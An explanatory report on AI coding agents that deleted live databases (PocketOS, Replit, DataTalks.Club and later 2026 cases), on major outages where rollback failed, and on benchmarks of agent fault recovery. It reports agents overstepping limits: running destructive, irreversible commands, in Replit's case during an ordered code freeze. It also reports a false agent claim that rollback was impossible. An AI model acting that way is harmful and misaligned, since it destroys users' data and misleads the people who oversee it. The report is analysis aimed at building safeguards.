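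Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. He writes that every Railway token has full access. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that customers couldn't easily tell which one to choose. Most of these tokens limit where the holder can act, for example to one project, but not what the holder can do there, so a token for PocketOS's live project might still have allowed the deletion.

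When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the live system used the same volume. It also quoted a safety rule it said it had broken. That rule forbids destructive Git commands unless the user requests them, so it didn't strictly cover storage volumes. A model writes this kind of explanation after it acts, and the explanation may not describe what led to the action.

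A customer who deleted a volume on Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API, which the agent used, deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API and now also delays deleting backups.

Crane restored the newest backup he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mail confirmations. The payment system was still billing some newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database.

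### How the PocketOS story changed

When Crane published his account on 25 April, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still hadn't been able to tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway kept offsite copies in case of hardware failures and natural disasters. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, connecting with Crane. Abdelwahab says that PocketOS got everything back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) also describes the recovery as apparently complete.

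Reports that predate this result are still in circulation. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, records "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. But the 30-hour figure is how long Crane had been waiting when he wrote, and his customers were already working again by then, with three months of records missing.

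Outlets also disagree about the date of the deletion. Leib calls Sunday 26 April "the day after the initial incident", which would put it on Saturday. Crane's own account suggests Friday 24 April. He calls 23 April the day before the incident, refers to "one Friday afternoon", and says the rental firms' trouble on Saturday morning followed the deletion. Leib dates Crane's announcement of the recovery to Sunday, while Tom's Hardware shows 27 April on the message, perhaps because of a time difference. If the data returned on Sunday, PocketOS was without it for about 30 to 60 hours.

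### Replit, July 2025

Replit's agent deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. According to Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduces, the agent then ruled out a rollback, saying it had destroyed every version of the database. He later wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

Replit's documentation already had the correct answer about rollbacks. According to a guide for new users quoted by The Stack, a rollback returns an app to an earlier checkpoint and reverses database changes. It also discards everything since that checkpoint, including the user's own edits.

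News reports repeated the agent's mistake about rollback or made the correction unclear. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* says that Lemkin could not roll back, then quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, saying that the company had backups. Fortune (2025) says that Lemkin recovered the data "manually", which sounds harder than the rollback he described. According to Fortune, he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Either would explain the false claim without an intention to deceive.

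Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. The company also improved its rollback system and worked on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation probably matters most, because an agent without access to the live database can't delete it, even if the agent is wrong about whether rollback would work.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

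DataTalks.Club runs free online courses. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, teaches Terraform, the tool that deleted his own course platform on the night of 26 February. Writing as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he describes how it happened:

1. Grigorev was setting up a different website and wanted it to share the course platform's private network, which would save $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, advised him to keep the projects separate, but he overruled it.
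2. He had changed laptops and left Terraform's state file on the old one. Terraform found an empty state and began creating a second copy of everything.
3. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
4. Meanwhile, he copied an archive of his Terraform files from the old laptop. The agent unpacked it, and the state file inside, which listed the live system, replaced the newer one.
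5. The agent had trouble deleting the remaining duplicates individually and said it would use Terraform's destroy command. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it continue.

The command deleted the network, the load balancers and the database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and course rankings. One table had more than 1.9 million rows.

Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but Terraform could destroy the live system only after the agent restored the old state file, which listed that system. Restoring a missing record is normally a sensible repair, but here it changed what the next command would delete.

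Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because AWS made a backup every night at 2 a.m. But he found that deleting the database had also deleted its automated snapshots. The AWS console still showed that the last one had been created, but he couldn't open it. He paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS replied in about 40 minutes. Its staff could see a snapshot that he couldn't, and they took about a day to make it available to him. If this was the 2 a.m. snapshot, it would have lacked the last 21 hours of homework, though Grigorev reports that AWS restored everything.

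His later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, adds that the agent was running in a mode that skips permission requests. Terraform's first plan listed about 100 new objects when he expected five or six, and the agent started creating them while he was still wondering why. He had told it not to touch the live system and to show him a list before deleting anything. Both instructions concerned the duplicates it was then removing one by one, and neither stopped it from later using a broader command.

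### Filling in the four fields

None of these agents wrote a recovery plan, so the table shows what one could have contained just before each deletion. The success signals and triggers are guesses at what a sensible author would have chosen, while the other entries come from the published accounts.

| Field | PocketOS | Replit | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior state | Backups on the volume itself; another copy three months old | A checkpoint that included the database | Nightly snapshots tied to the database |
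| Success signal | The credential error stops in staging | Live data unchanged, because of the freeze | Duplicates gone; course site still loads |
| Rollback trigger | Any fault in the live system | Any missing data | Course site stops loading |
| Handoff owner | Crane, who contacted Railway on X | Lemkin | Grigorev, without technical support from AWS |

An agent at PocketOS or DataTalks.Club could honestly have written in the prior-state field that recent backups existed, but this would have been misleading because the deletions removed the backups along with the data. A gate that checked only whether a snapshot existed, was complete and was about the right size would have accepted the entry. The gate also has to check whether the copy will survive the action. That check would have blocked both deletions unless the owner was willing to rely on a three-month-old copy at PocketOS or proceed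 with no known copy at DataTalks.Club.

The gate would first have had to detect the action. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the volume with a web request sent from the command line, so a gate that checked only calls to Railway's own tools would have missed it. A token limited to changing domains would have blocked the request even if the gate had missed it.

Requiring human approval probably wouldn't have prevented the deletion at DataTalks.Club. Grigorev knows Terraform well and saw that the agent was about to run the destroy command, but he thought the state file listed only the duplicates. He might have realized his mistake if an approval request had named the course database. Software could also have stopped the command by checking the age of each object, since every duplicate was less than two hours old.

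In the Replit case, a false entry in the recovery plan might have prevented the harm. If the agent had written before the deletion that no rollback was possible, the gate should have sent the deletion to Lemkin for approval, and he would surely have refused because he had forbidden changes. After the deletion, the same false belief became harmful because it could have led him to give up on recovering the data. It would have been simpler to enforce the code freeze outside the model, since the gate could then have blocked every change without checking a plan.

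The success signals would have done little to prevent these losses. At PocketOS, the obvious signal was in staging, so it might have looked healthy while the rental firms had no bookings. A check of the live system would have revealed the deletion sooner but not prevented it. A rollback trigger would have helped most at Replit, provided that software outside the agent carried out the rollback. That software would have restored the database to its checkpoint without relying on the agent's judgment of whether this was possible. The other two companies had no rollback available for a trigger to start.

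The handoff owner mattered much more at PocketOS than at DataTalks.Club. Railway restored the data about 30 minutes after Cooper and Crane were in contact, but Crane had already waited more than 30 hours. An agreed emergency contact might have saved most of that time. Crane says he alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion and got a reply that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". He later said that Cooper stepped in "the moment he found out". These statements are hard to reconcile, but they suggest that the reply didn't mean anybody had agreed to recover the data.

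Grigorev could have saved perhaps an hour by paying for support in advance, but AWS would still have needed about a day to make the hidden snapshot available. A separate backup that he controlled would have helped much more. His new nightly test creates a database from the latest backup in 20 to 30 minutes and runs a query on it. He also exports copies to separate storage, turned on deletion protection, and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He kept everything in one AWS account, though, so an agent that obtained his full credentials might still be able to delete the copies.

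### False claims that data was lost

In all three cases, someone received a false indication that the data could not be recovered. Replit's agent said so directly. Railway's interface showed no available backups, and its documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Grigorev's console showed no snapshot even though AWS still had one. Railway seems to have been uncertain in its first messages. Tom's Hardware says those messages indicated that recovery was impossible, whereas Crane complained that he couldn't get a yes or a no.

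An owner should therefore contact the provider before accepting that data is lost, and keep any remaining copies untouched in the meantime. But a recovery plan should not list a provider's hidden copies as the prior state. Neither Crane nor Grigorev knew that those copies existed, what they contained or how long a restore would take.

A late recovery can also create new work. PocketOS went back to an old database, and its customers had begun rebuilding their bookings when the original data was recovered. Somebody presumably had to merge the two sets of records without losing new bookings or duplicating old ones. The recovery plan should specify who will do this, because new records accumulate in the temporary system while people wait.

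### Cases from the second half of 2026

In October, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 ruled out AI after newspapers reported that an AI agent had erased the finished edit of its reality series *The Challenge Sverige* a month before the premiere. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, traced the claim to unnamed sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet. At that point, TV4 confirmed only a technical breakdown and said it didn't know of any AI involvement. The next day, Tom's Hardware blamed an agent in its headline, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, although its article mentioned that TV4's investigation had found "the human factor" responsible. When TV4 ruled out AI, it said a backup had also failed, as Priestley (2026) reported by 19 October in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*.

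Given TV4's public account, this case shouldn't count as an agent deletion unless better evidence appears. It is still a useful example of an incomplete prior state. The raw footage survived, so editors could remake the series, but the cuts they had already made were lost. TV4 postponed the premiere to 2027.

A better example of an agent's mistake comes from July, though it rests on one developer's Reddit post. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5, working on a personal website with direct access to the site's live database, ran "migrate diff", a command that compares database layouts. The command needs a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds, and the agent gave it the address of the live one. This affected all 22 tables. Two disappeared because the files used for rebuilding were out of date and didn't include them. Backups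 restored only part of the data, and the developer had to refill the rest from other sources.

A gate that relied on the command's name would probably have classed "diff" as harmless reading. Checking the address would have revealed the danger, because the command expects a disposable database and was given a live one. The agent promptly and correctly told the developer that it had destroyed the database, which made the damage known sooner, but there were no backups to restore from.

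An attempted rollback can itself delete data. In August, the Tom's Hardware article *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* described an agent that, while trying to undo an earlier error, mistook the developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it. The gate should therefore check an undo command as strictly as the original action, including exactly which files it will delete.

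An ordinary synced folder can be enough to recover files that an agent deletes by mistake. In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, said that Claude had deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. This is also one person's account, but Baude gave his name, and an ordinary failure could explain what he described.

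### Why these cases give no failure rate

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security vendor Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Nobody knows how many comparable actions agents took in the same period, so the failure rate is unknown. 188 failures would be about one in 5,300 if agents took a million such actions, and about one in 5.3 million if they took a billion. The number of failures is also unknown, because companies can repair damage without announcing it.

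Some reports are also hard to check. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* relies on a Reddit post that the poster has since deleted. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* covers the same post, so it isn't an independent report, but it gives a plausible cause. A junction is a link that makes one folder appear inside another, and an agent that clears out the outer folder can follow the link and delete files elsewhere.

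Dramatic cases, such as an agent deleting a company's database in nine seconds, are more likely to reach the news than routine ones, such as an agent deleting a test file and restoring it. Actions that a gate blocked go unreported for the same reason, so a count of publicised losses can't be used to estimate how often existing safeguards work.

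## Outages in which going back did not restore service

PocketOS, DataTalks.Club and Replit's customer mainly needed a usable copy of their data. A larger service can restore such a copy, or the previous version of its software, and still stay down. Detailed official accounts exist for seven outages between 2012 and 2025 in which recovery went wrong. None of these accounts lists an AI agent as a cause, but each company relied on an assumption about recovery that an agent could easily include in its own plan.

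### Knight Capital's old order code

The stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012, and an attempted rollback made the fault worse. The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had added a feature to its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and nobody tested whether the function still worked. The new feature reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on. The failure then developed like this:

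1. From 27 July, Knight copied the new code to the router's servers over several days. A technician missed one of the eight.
2. On 1 August, orders with the flag arrived. Seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept trading because it couldn't tell that an order was complete.
3. Staff who were looking for the fault removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

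The old version had apparently been safe in July because no orders carried the flag. By 1 August orders did carry it, so the same version was dangerous. Releasing the code over several days couldn't reveal the danger, because the feature was for a stock exchange programme that didn't start until that day.

In total, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. A complete rollback would also have stopped the router from accepting flagged orders. Disconnecting the router would have been simpler, but Knight's staff had no guidance on when to do that. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, which was something like a rollback trigger, but exceeding it didn't stop the trading, and the monitoring screen didn't display the limit. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that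 it didn't own.

Suppose an online shop's new checkout program marks gift orders with a code that the previous program used for test orders. If an agent restores the previous program, the warehouse will treat every waiting gift order as a test and never send it.

### Facebook's engineers locked out

On 4 October 2021, a command meant to measure spare capacity during routine maintenance disconnected Facebook's backbone, the private network that links its data centres (Facebook, 2021). Facebook had a tool to stop commands like this, but a bug prevented it from doing so. Engineers then couldn't log in to the equipment they had to repair.

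A safety feature then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites run DNS servers, which translate a web name into the numerical address of a machine. A site that can't reach the data centres is designed to treat its own connection as faulty and stop advertising its DNS servers to the rest of the internet. This time every site lost contact at once, so nobody outside could find the DNS servers, even though they were still running.

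Facebook's usual remote access and its separate emergency network were both down. Many of the engineers' repair tools also failed because they relied on DNS. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where locks and procedures meant to keep out intruders slowed them down. The outage lasted almost six hours, according to ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company.

Facebook couldn't switch everything back on all at once, because power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts and a sudden surge might have caused new failures. The restart went smoothly because staff had regularly practised taking a service, a data centre or a whole region offline and bringing it back, though they had never practised losing the entire backbone.

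Facebook concluded that strong security was worth a slower recovery from a rare accident. That seems reasonable, but a recovery plan for such a network should count travel to the data centre as part of the recovery time.

An agent that changes a firewall rule can lock out the engineer who is its handoff owner. The plan may contain the right command for restoring the rule, but the engineer can't run it without a connection. One solution is to have the firewall restore the old rule after five minutes unless the engineer confirms that they can still log in. The timer has to run on the firewall itself because the agent may also have lost its connection.

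### CrowdStrike's crashed computers

CrowdStrike, a security company, withdrew a faulty update 78 minutes after releasing it on 19 July 2024. By then the update had affected an estimated 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

The update was a file of detection rules for CrowdStrike's sensor, a program that watches a computer for attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one new rule examined a 21st value, but the sensor supplied only 20. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, it crashed Windows.

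According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), computers that came online after the faulty update was withdrawn at 05:27 UTC were safe. The withdrawal did not repair computers that had already crashed. Part of the sensor loads early when Windows starts, so a restarted computer could crash again before it received a correction. GeekWire reported that the remedy was to start each computer in safe mode, a stripped-down form of Windows, and delete the faulty file. At ten minutes per computer, 8.5 million repairs would take about 1.4 million hours. By 29 July, the number of sensors online was back to about 99% of its earlier level.

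CrowdStrike had reason to trust the file because rules of the same type had worked in March and April. Those rules accepted anything in the 21st field, however, so the sensor never had to read it. The software that checked new rules also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values. CrowdStrike released new sensor versions in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind, but it did not release rule files in stages. If the file had gone to 1% of the affected computers first, it would have crashed about 85,000. CrowdStrike has since added staged releases for rule files and promised to test rollbacks.

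A saved copy of the old software is not enough to restore a broken device if the device has to be working to load it. Suppose an agent updates 300 barcode scanners in the shop's warehouse and none of them will start. Someone then has to repair each scanner by hand, and the plan should include who will do this and how long it will take.

### GitHub's two sets of changes

On 21 October 2018, GitHub, which hosts software projects, lost the connection to its main data centre. The connection returned after 43 seconds, but GitHub's service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes.

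GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) attributes the outage to a mismatch between two automatic systems. A program called Orchestrator decides which database servers accept changes. When the US East Coast data centre became unreachable, Orchestrator switched that role to servers on the West Coast, as configured. But GitHub's other programs still ran on the East Coast, and they worked badly when each database request had to cross the country.

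Moving the job back to the East Coast would have lost data, because the West Coast databases had accepted almost 40 minutes of changes that the East Coast lacked. The East Coast databases also held a few seconds of changes that had never reached the West Coast, including 954 in one of the busiest groups of servers. GitHub decided to keep the western changes, even though many people wouldn't be able to use the site in the meantime.

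GitHub's engineers rebuilt the East Coast databases from backups and then copied the newer changes across. Loading several terabytes took hours. GitHub tested its restore procedure at least once a day, so staff knew how long a restore took, but they had never had to rebuild a whole group of servers this way.

The forecast was also wrong. At 06:51 UTC, engineers expected to finish in about two hours because they assumed the copies would keep catching up at a steady rate. Progress slowed as people in Europe and the United States started work and made more changes. By 13:15 the copies were falling further behind. Engineers added servers to share the load and completed the move back at 16:24, more than nine hours after they made the forecast.

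That still left over 5 million notifications to other companies' systems waiting to go out. The software dropped about 200,000 of them as expired before engineers noticed and extended the time limit.

An agent that moves a shop to a new database could truthfully write in its recovery plan that the old one is still running. But once the new database accepts an order, which may happen within a second of the move, the agent can no longer simply switch back, because the old database doesn't have that order.

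### Atlassian's two-week restore

In April 2022, Atlassian accidentally deleted customers' sites, and some customers waited up to 14 days for service to be restored even though the company had good backups. Atlassian makes Jira and Confluence, which organisations use to track work and share documents. It had meant to remove only an obsolete app from the sites, but the team that requested the deletion supplied the identifiers of whole sites instead of the app's, and the deletion tool accepted either kind without a warning. On 5 April, between 07:38 and 08:01 UTC, a script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers, according to Atlassian (2022).

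The script had passed several checks:

- Reviewers looked at which command the script used, but not at the identifiers.
- A run on a test system couldn't reveal the mistake because those identifiers didn't exist there.
- A first run on 30 live sites removed only the app, because its list dated from before the mix-up.

The run on 30 sites looks like a canary, but it tested the script with different data from the data that caused the harm.

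Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions followed a standard procedure. A customer complained at 07:46, eight minutes after the script started. If the script worked at a steady pace, it had deleted about 300 sites by then and had almost 600 left. Atlassian didn't declare an incident until 08:17, after the script had finished.

Atlassian could restore a single site, or restore every customer to a new system, but it couldn't restore several hundred selected sites to the system everyone else was using. Each database held records from many customers, so loading an entire backup would have erased recent work on unaffected sites. Staff had to extract each deleted site's records and put them back separately.

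The first method created a new site and moved the old records into it, which took about 70 steps and 48 hours for each batch. New sites had new identifiers, so engineers also had to correct every record that referred to an old one. At that rate, Atlassian would have needed three weeks. A second method reused the old identifiers, which removed more than half of the steps and reduced the time to about 12 hours. Atlassian restored 112 sites with the first method and 771 with the second. More than 450 support engineers helped check the results.

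Atlassian limited the data loss to five minutes, well within its one-hour recovery point objective, but missed its recovery time objective. A recovery plan that gave only the age of the backup would have looked excellent because it would have left out how long the restoration would take.

The deletion also removed customers' contact details and the site addresses they needed to fill in the support form. Many customers therefore couldn't report the problem the normal way, and Atlassian took days to compile a reliable list of people to contact. Atlassian has since decided to require a soft delete, with a tested rollback plan, before it erases any customer data. In a progress report that November, Atlassian (2022) described a planned delay before site deletions and said fewer of its services could now delete anything.

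### Cloudflare's killswitch

A *killswitch* turns off part of a running system quickly, without a new release. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare caused an outage by using one. It was the second of two outages that led the company to release configuration changes in stages.

Cloudflare's engineers increased how much of each web request the company's firewall could inspect, to protect customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Customers didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers used the killswitch to turn off its rules.

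The engineers had used the killswitch several times before and followed the written procedure. But they had never used it on a rule with the action "execute", which runs a further set of rules. The killswitch correctly skipped the rule. Other code then tried to read the rule's results, which did not exist, and failed, so visitors received an error instead of a web page. This bug had been in the code for years.

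The change reached all of Cloudflare's servers within about a minute, and automatic alerts went off at 08:50 UTC. Cloudflare says that engineers identified the problem shortly after the change, but they didn't reverse it until 09:11, 21 minutes after the alerts. Reversing it restored all traffic by 09:12.

The Surfing Complexity post *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) strongly favours killswitches because engineers need ways to change a running system when something unexpected happens, but it adds that features meant to improve reliability can also fail. An agent should therefore treat an emergency switch as a change that needs its own success signal and a way to undo it, even when the plan lists the switch as a safeguard.

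### Metastable failure

Sometimes a service stays down even after engineers completely remove the original cause of the outage. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a single explanation for such cases. In a *metastable failure*, a temporary shock overloads a system, and the system's reaction keeps it overloaded after the shock has passed.

Retries are the most common reaction of this kind. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. A service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. Another task on the same machines reduces its capacity to 600. Requests queue up, and the programs that sent them give up waiting and send them again. If every request is sent twice, the load doubles to 1,400.

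| Situation | Capacity per second | Requests per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1,000 | 700 | Works |
| The other task starts | 600 | 700, rising to 1,400 | Overloaded |
| Engineers stop the other task | 1,000 | 1,400 | Still overloaded |
| Engineers admit only 450 new requests | 1,000 | At most 900 | Queue clears |
| Engineers admit everyone again | 1,000 | 700 | Works |

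The third row matters most for a recovery plan. If an agent had started the other task, stopping it would be a perfect rollback, since it would return the machines to exactly their earlier state. But 1,400 requests a second are still arriving, and the queue is so long that many answers reach their senders too late. The senders then try again, so much of the service's work goes into answers that nobody is waiting for.

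If each request can arrive *r* times, the service is sure to recover from a shock by itself only when the number of new requests per second is below capacity divided by *r*, which here is 1,000 / 2 = 500. Charapko (2024) uses the same threshold in a similar example. Between 500 and 1,000 requests a second, the service works normally, but a large enough shock can leave it overloaded even after the shock ends. The shop could stay below the threshold by buying more servers, but these would be partly idle on most days. Charapko considers it acceptable to operate in the vulnerable range, and most companies probably do.

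A cache, a store of recent answers, can put a service far into this range. In another of Huang and colleagues' examples, a database can handle 300 requests a second, and a cache that answers 90% of requests lets the service handle 3,000. If an agent empties the cache to fix a stale price, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer. Turning the cache back on may not help, because it is still empty and can refill only with answers from the overloaded database.

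Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and examined 22 metastable failures, which continue after their trigger is gone, at 11 organisations. At least four of AWS's 15 major outages over a decade were metastable. Retries sustained more than half of the 22 failures, and engineers directly reduced the load in over 55%. The reports were often vague, so some classifications are judgements. Microsoft's Swedish outage of September 2026 also seems to have been metastable, although restarts rather than retries sustained it.

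Brooker (2021) agrees with Bronson and colleagues that the root cause is the loop, not the event that set it off, but thinks they overstated how new the idea was, since control engineers and researchers in other fields already knew such problems well. A recovery plan that lists only the agent's change and how to reverse it deals with the event but not the loop. To break the loop, the plan also needs a way to reduce the load, for example by showing half of the shop's customers a waiting page for ten minutes. Agents may also be part of the loop, since they often retry failed tool calls.

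### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS repaired the fault that started its October 2025 outage in under three hours, but one affected service took over 11 more hours to recover fully.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the start to the software that maintains DNS records for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. One program writes plans that list the addresses to publish, and three copies of a second program apply them. On the night of 19 October, the following happened in AWS's Northern Virginia region:

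1. The first copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and then ran into long delays.
2. The second copy applied a much newer plan and started to delete old ones.
3. The first copy finally applied its plan, which was now out of date, and overwrote the newer one.
4. The second copy deleted that plan because it was so old. DynamoDB's address record was now empty.

The deletion also left the software unable to apply any later plan, so people had to repair the record by hand. The first copy's check was correct when it was made but out of date by the time the copy acted. A gate that checks a recovery plan long before the agent's command runs has the same weakness.

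By 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, engineers had restored the record, but EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, did not recover as expected. EC2's management software keeps a *lease*, a regularly renewed connection, with each physical machine, and EC2 can't start a new virtual server on a machine without one. Leases had slowly expired while DynamoDB was unreachable.

When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew the leases of a very large number of machines at once. The renewals took so long that they timed out before finishing, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It fits the definition of a metastable failure because the software was still making no progress after the original cause had gone.

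| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's address record becomes empty |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the record; lease renewals get stuck |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the management software |
| 5:28 a.m. | The software holds leases on all machines, but network setup for new servers has a backlog |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network setup returns to normal speed |
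| 1:50 p.m. | Engineers have lifted the limits and EC2 works normally |

Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy, but customers had trouble starting new ones. AWS had no established procedure for the stuck renewals. Engineers tried several remedies before limiting the incoming work and restarting the software, which emptied its queues.

Because of the backlog, health checks examined new servers whose network connections weren't ready. The checks repeatedly removed parts of AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, and then put them back. Some of the removed parts were working. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off these automatic removals, which brought the healthy parts back.

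### Tests that might have exposed the problem

Before each outage, a sensible engineer could have made a claim about recovery that sounded right. Usually there was a fairly simple test that might have shown otherwise:

| Outage | Reasonable claim | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Removing the new code returns the router to last week's behaviour | Send one flagged order to the old version on a test machine |
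| Facebook | Engineers can undo a network change remotely | Cut a data centre off from the backbone and DNS, then try to log in |
| CrowdStrike | We can withdraw a bad file in about an hour | Crash a test computer with a bad file, withdraw the file, and wait |
| GitHub | The West Coast can take over, and we can switch back | Break the link for a minute while test programs make changes, then switch back |
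| Atlassian | Our backups work, and we often restore a customer's site | Delete 50 test sites together and time their return |
| Cloudflare | The killswitch safely turns off any rule | Use it on one rule of each type on a test server |
| AWS | Other services recover once DynamoDB does | Let all leases expire in a full-sized test system, then reconnect it |

These tests are easy to think of now that everyone knows what broke, but before 1 August 2012 the people at Knight could have listed many other things to test. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013), the engineer John Allspaw warned against reading the SEC's order as a post-mortem. For example, the SEC wrote that a second technician's check could have found the missed server. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the people at Knight saw no need for a check at the time.

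GitHub and Atlassian had both practised restoring less than they eventually lost. A recovery plan could state the largest restore anyone has completed and how long it took, which doesn't require guessing the fault. A gate can then compare the size of that restore with the size of the action. If Atlassian's largest practised restore was ten sites, a script listing 883 identifiers should have stopped at ten. This rule would have worked even if nobody had noticed that the identifiers were wrong, provided the gate counted each deletion as a possible restore.

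The plan could also list everything the restore needs, such as a network, a login service, DNS and the owner's phone number. The gate would block any action that might break something on the list. This would have helped at Facebook only if someone had known that the emergency network could fail together with the backbone, so the list needs to be tested in occasional drills.

A full-sized test can be very expensive. AWS can't easily duplicate its Northern Virginia region for testing, though it is adding tests of how the lease software recovers at scale. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) suggests a cheaper approach, in which engineers use mathematical models, simulations and small imitation services to predict when a service could become trapped. An agent could run such a simulation before a large change, but the prediction would be only as accurate as the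 simulation's model of how programs retry.

### How often rollback works

These seven outages, like the publicised deletions by agents, can't show how often rollback fails. Isaacs and colleagues note that ordinary safeguards such as timeouts and retries handle the vast majority of failures in cloud systems, and that metastable failures are rare.

Going back still helped in some of these outages. Cloudflare's reversal ended its outage within about a minute, and CrowdStrike's protected every computer that came online later. Going back clearly added to the damage in only one of the seven outages, Knight's.

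Huang and colleagues list 21 public incidents of metastable failure, an especially difficult kind of outage. In three of them, or about 14%, the remedies included a configuration rollback. That isn't a success rate, since many of the incidents began with a surge of traffic or a power failure and had no configuration change to reverse.

A configuration change was among the triggers in four of the 21 outages. Engineers rolled the change back in three of them and stopped its release in the fourth. In all four, they also had to do something else, such as turning away traffic, restarting servers or changing a policy.

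## How well AI agents recover in tests

Researchers who test AI agents plant the fault themselves, so unlike the engineers in those outages, they already know what broke and what a correct recovery looks like.

To migrate the online shop's database safely, an agent must be able to change the table layout correctly when nothing goes wrong, notice when something does, restore the database to its earlier state, and write a recovery plan beforehand that would work if someone followed it. An agent can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, it might write a correct migration script for a test database but fail to notice that the live one is losing postcodes. Many tests instead measure whether the agent finishes its task despite a fault, which it can often do by trying again or using another tool, without restoring anything.

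### Noticing a fault

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 tasks in simulated systems, such as a travel booking service and a file system. Software around the tools introduced one fault per run: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a believable wrong value. An AI judge that didn't know whether there had been a fault then read the agent's next message and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

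The agents caught 91% of explicit errors but only 59% of wrong values, and they reported a problem in 27% of trials in which nothing was wrong. A rollback trigger that relied on the agent's own alarm would therefore miss about two in five wrong values and often fire unnecessarily. The judge agreed with a human reader in 86% of the trials they both assessed.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovered about equally often. In a separate test with two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, telling the agent to check every tool result didn't help it notice faults.

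Kraishan also ran the same model on the same task twice with no fault, and the two runs ended in the same state only 63% of the time, so a recovery rate of 60% might reflect ordinary variation. Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 40%.

### Finishing after a fault

*UndoBench* separates recovery from general competence by running each task twice, once with a fault and once without. It counts a recovery only if the agent also completed the fault-free run. The benchmark has 36 workflows and 36 fault scenarios in areas such as payments, databases and cloud services, but the main results come from 12 workflows set aside for testing.

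In the main experiment, an outside service made the requested change and then the reply was lost. The recovery software either simply repeated the call, up to three times, or attached an idempotency key so that a service could recognise the repeat:

| Model | Fault-free tasks completed | Recovery with simple retries | Recovery with keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B together | 83.5% | 42.8% | 53.5% |
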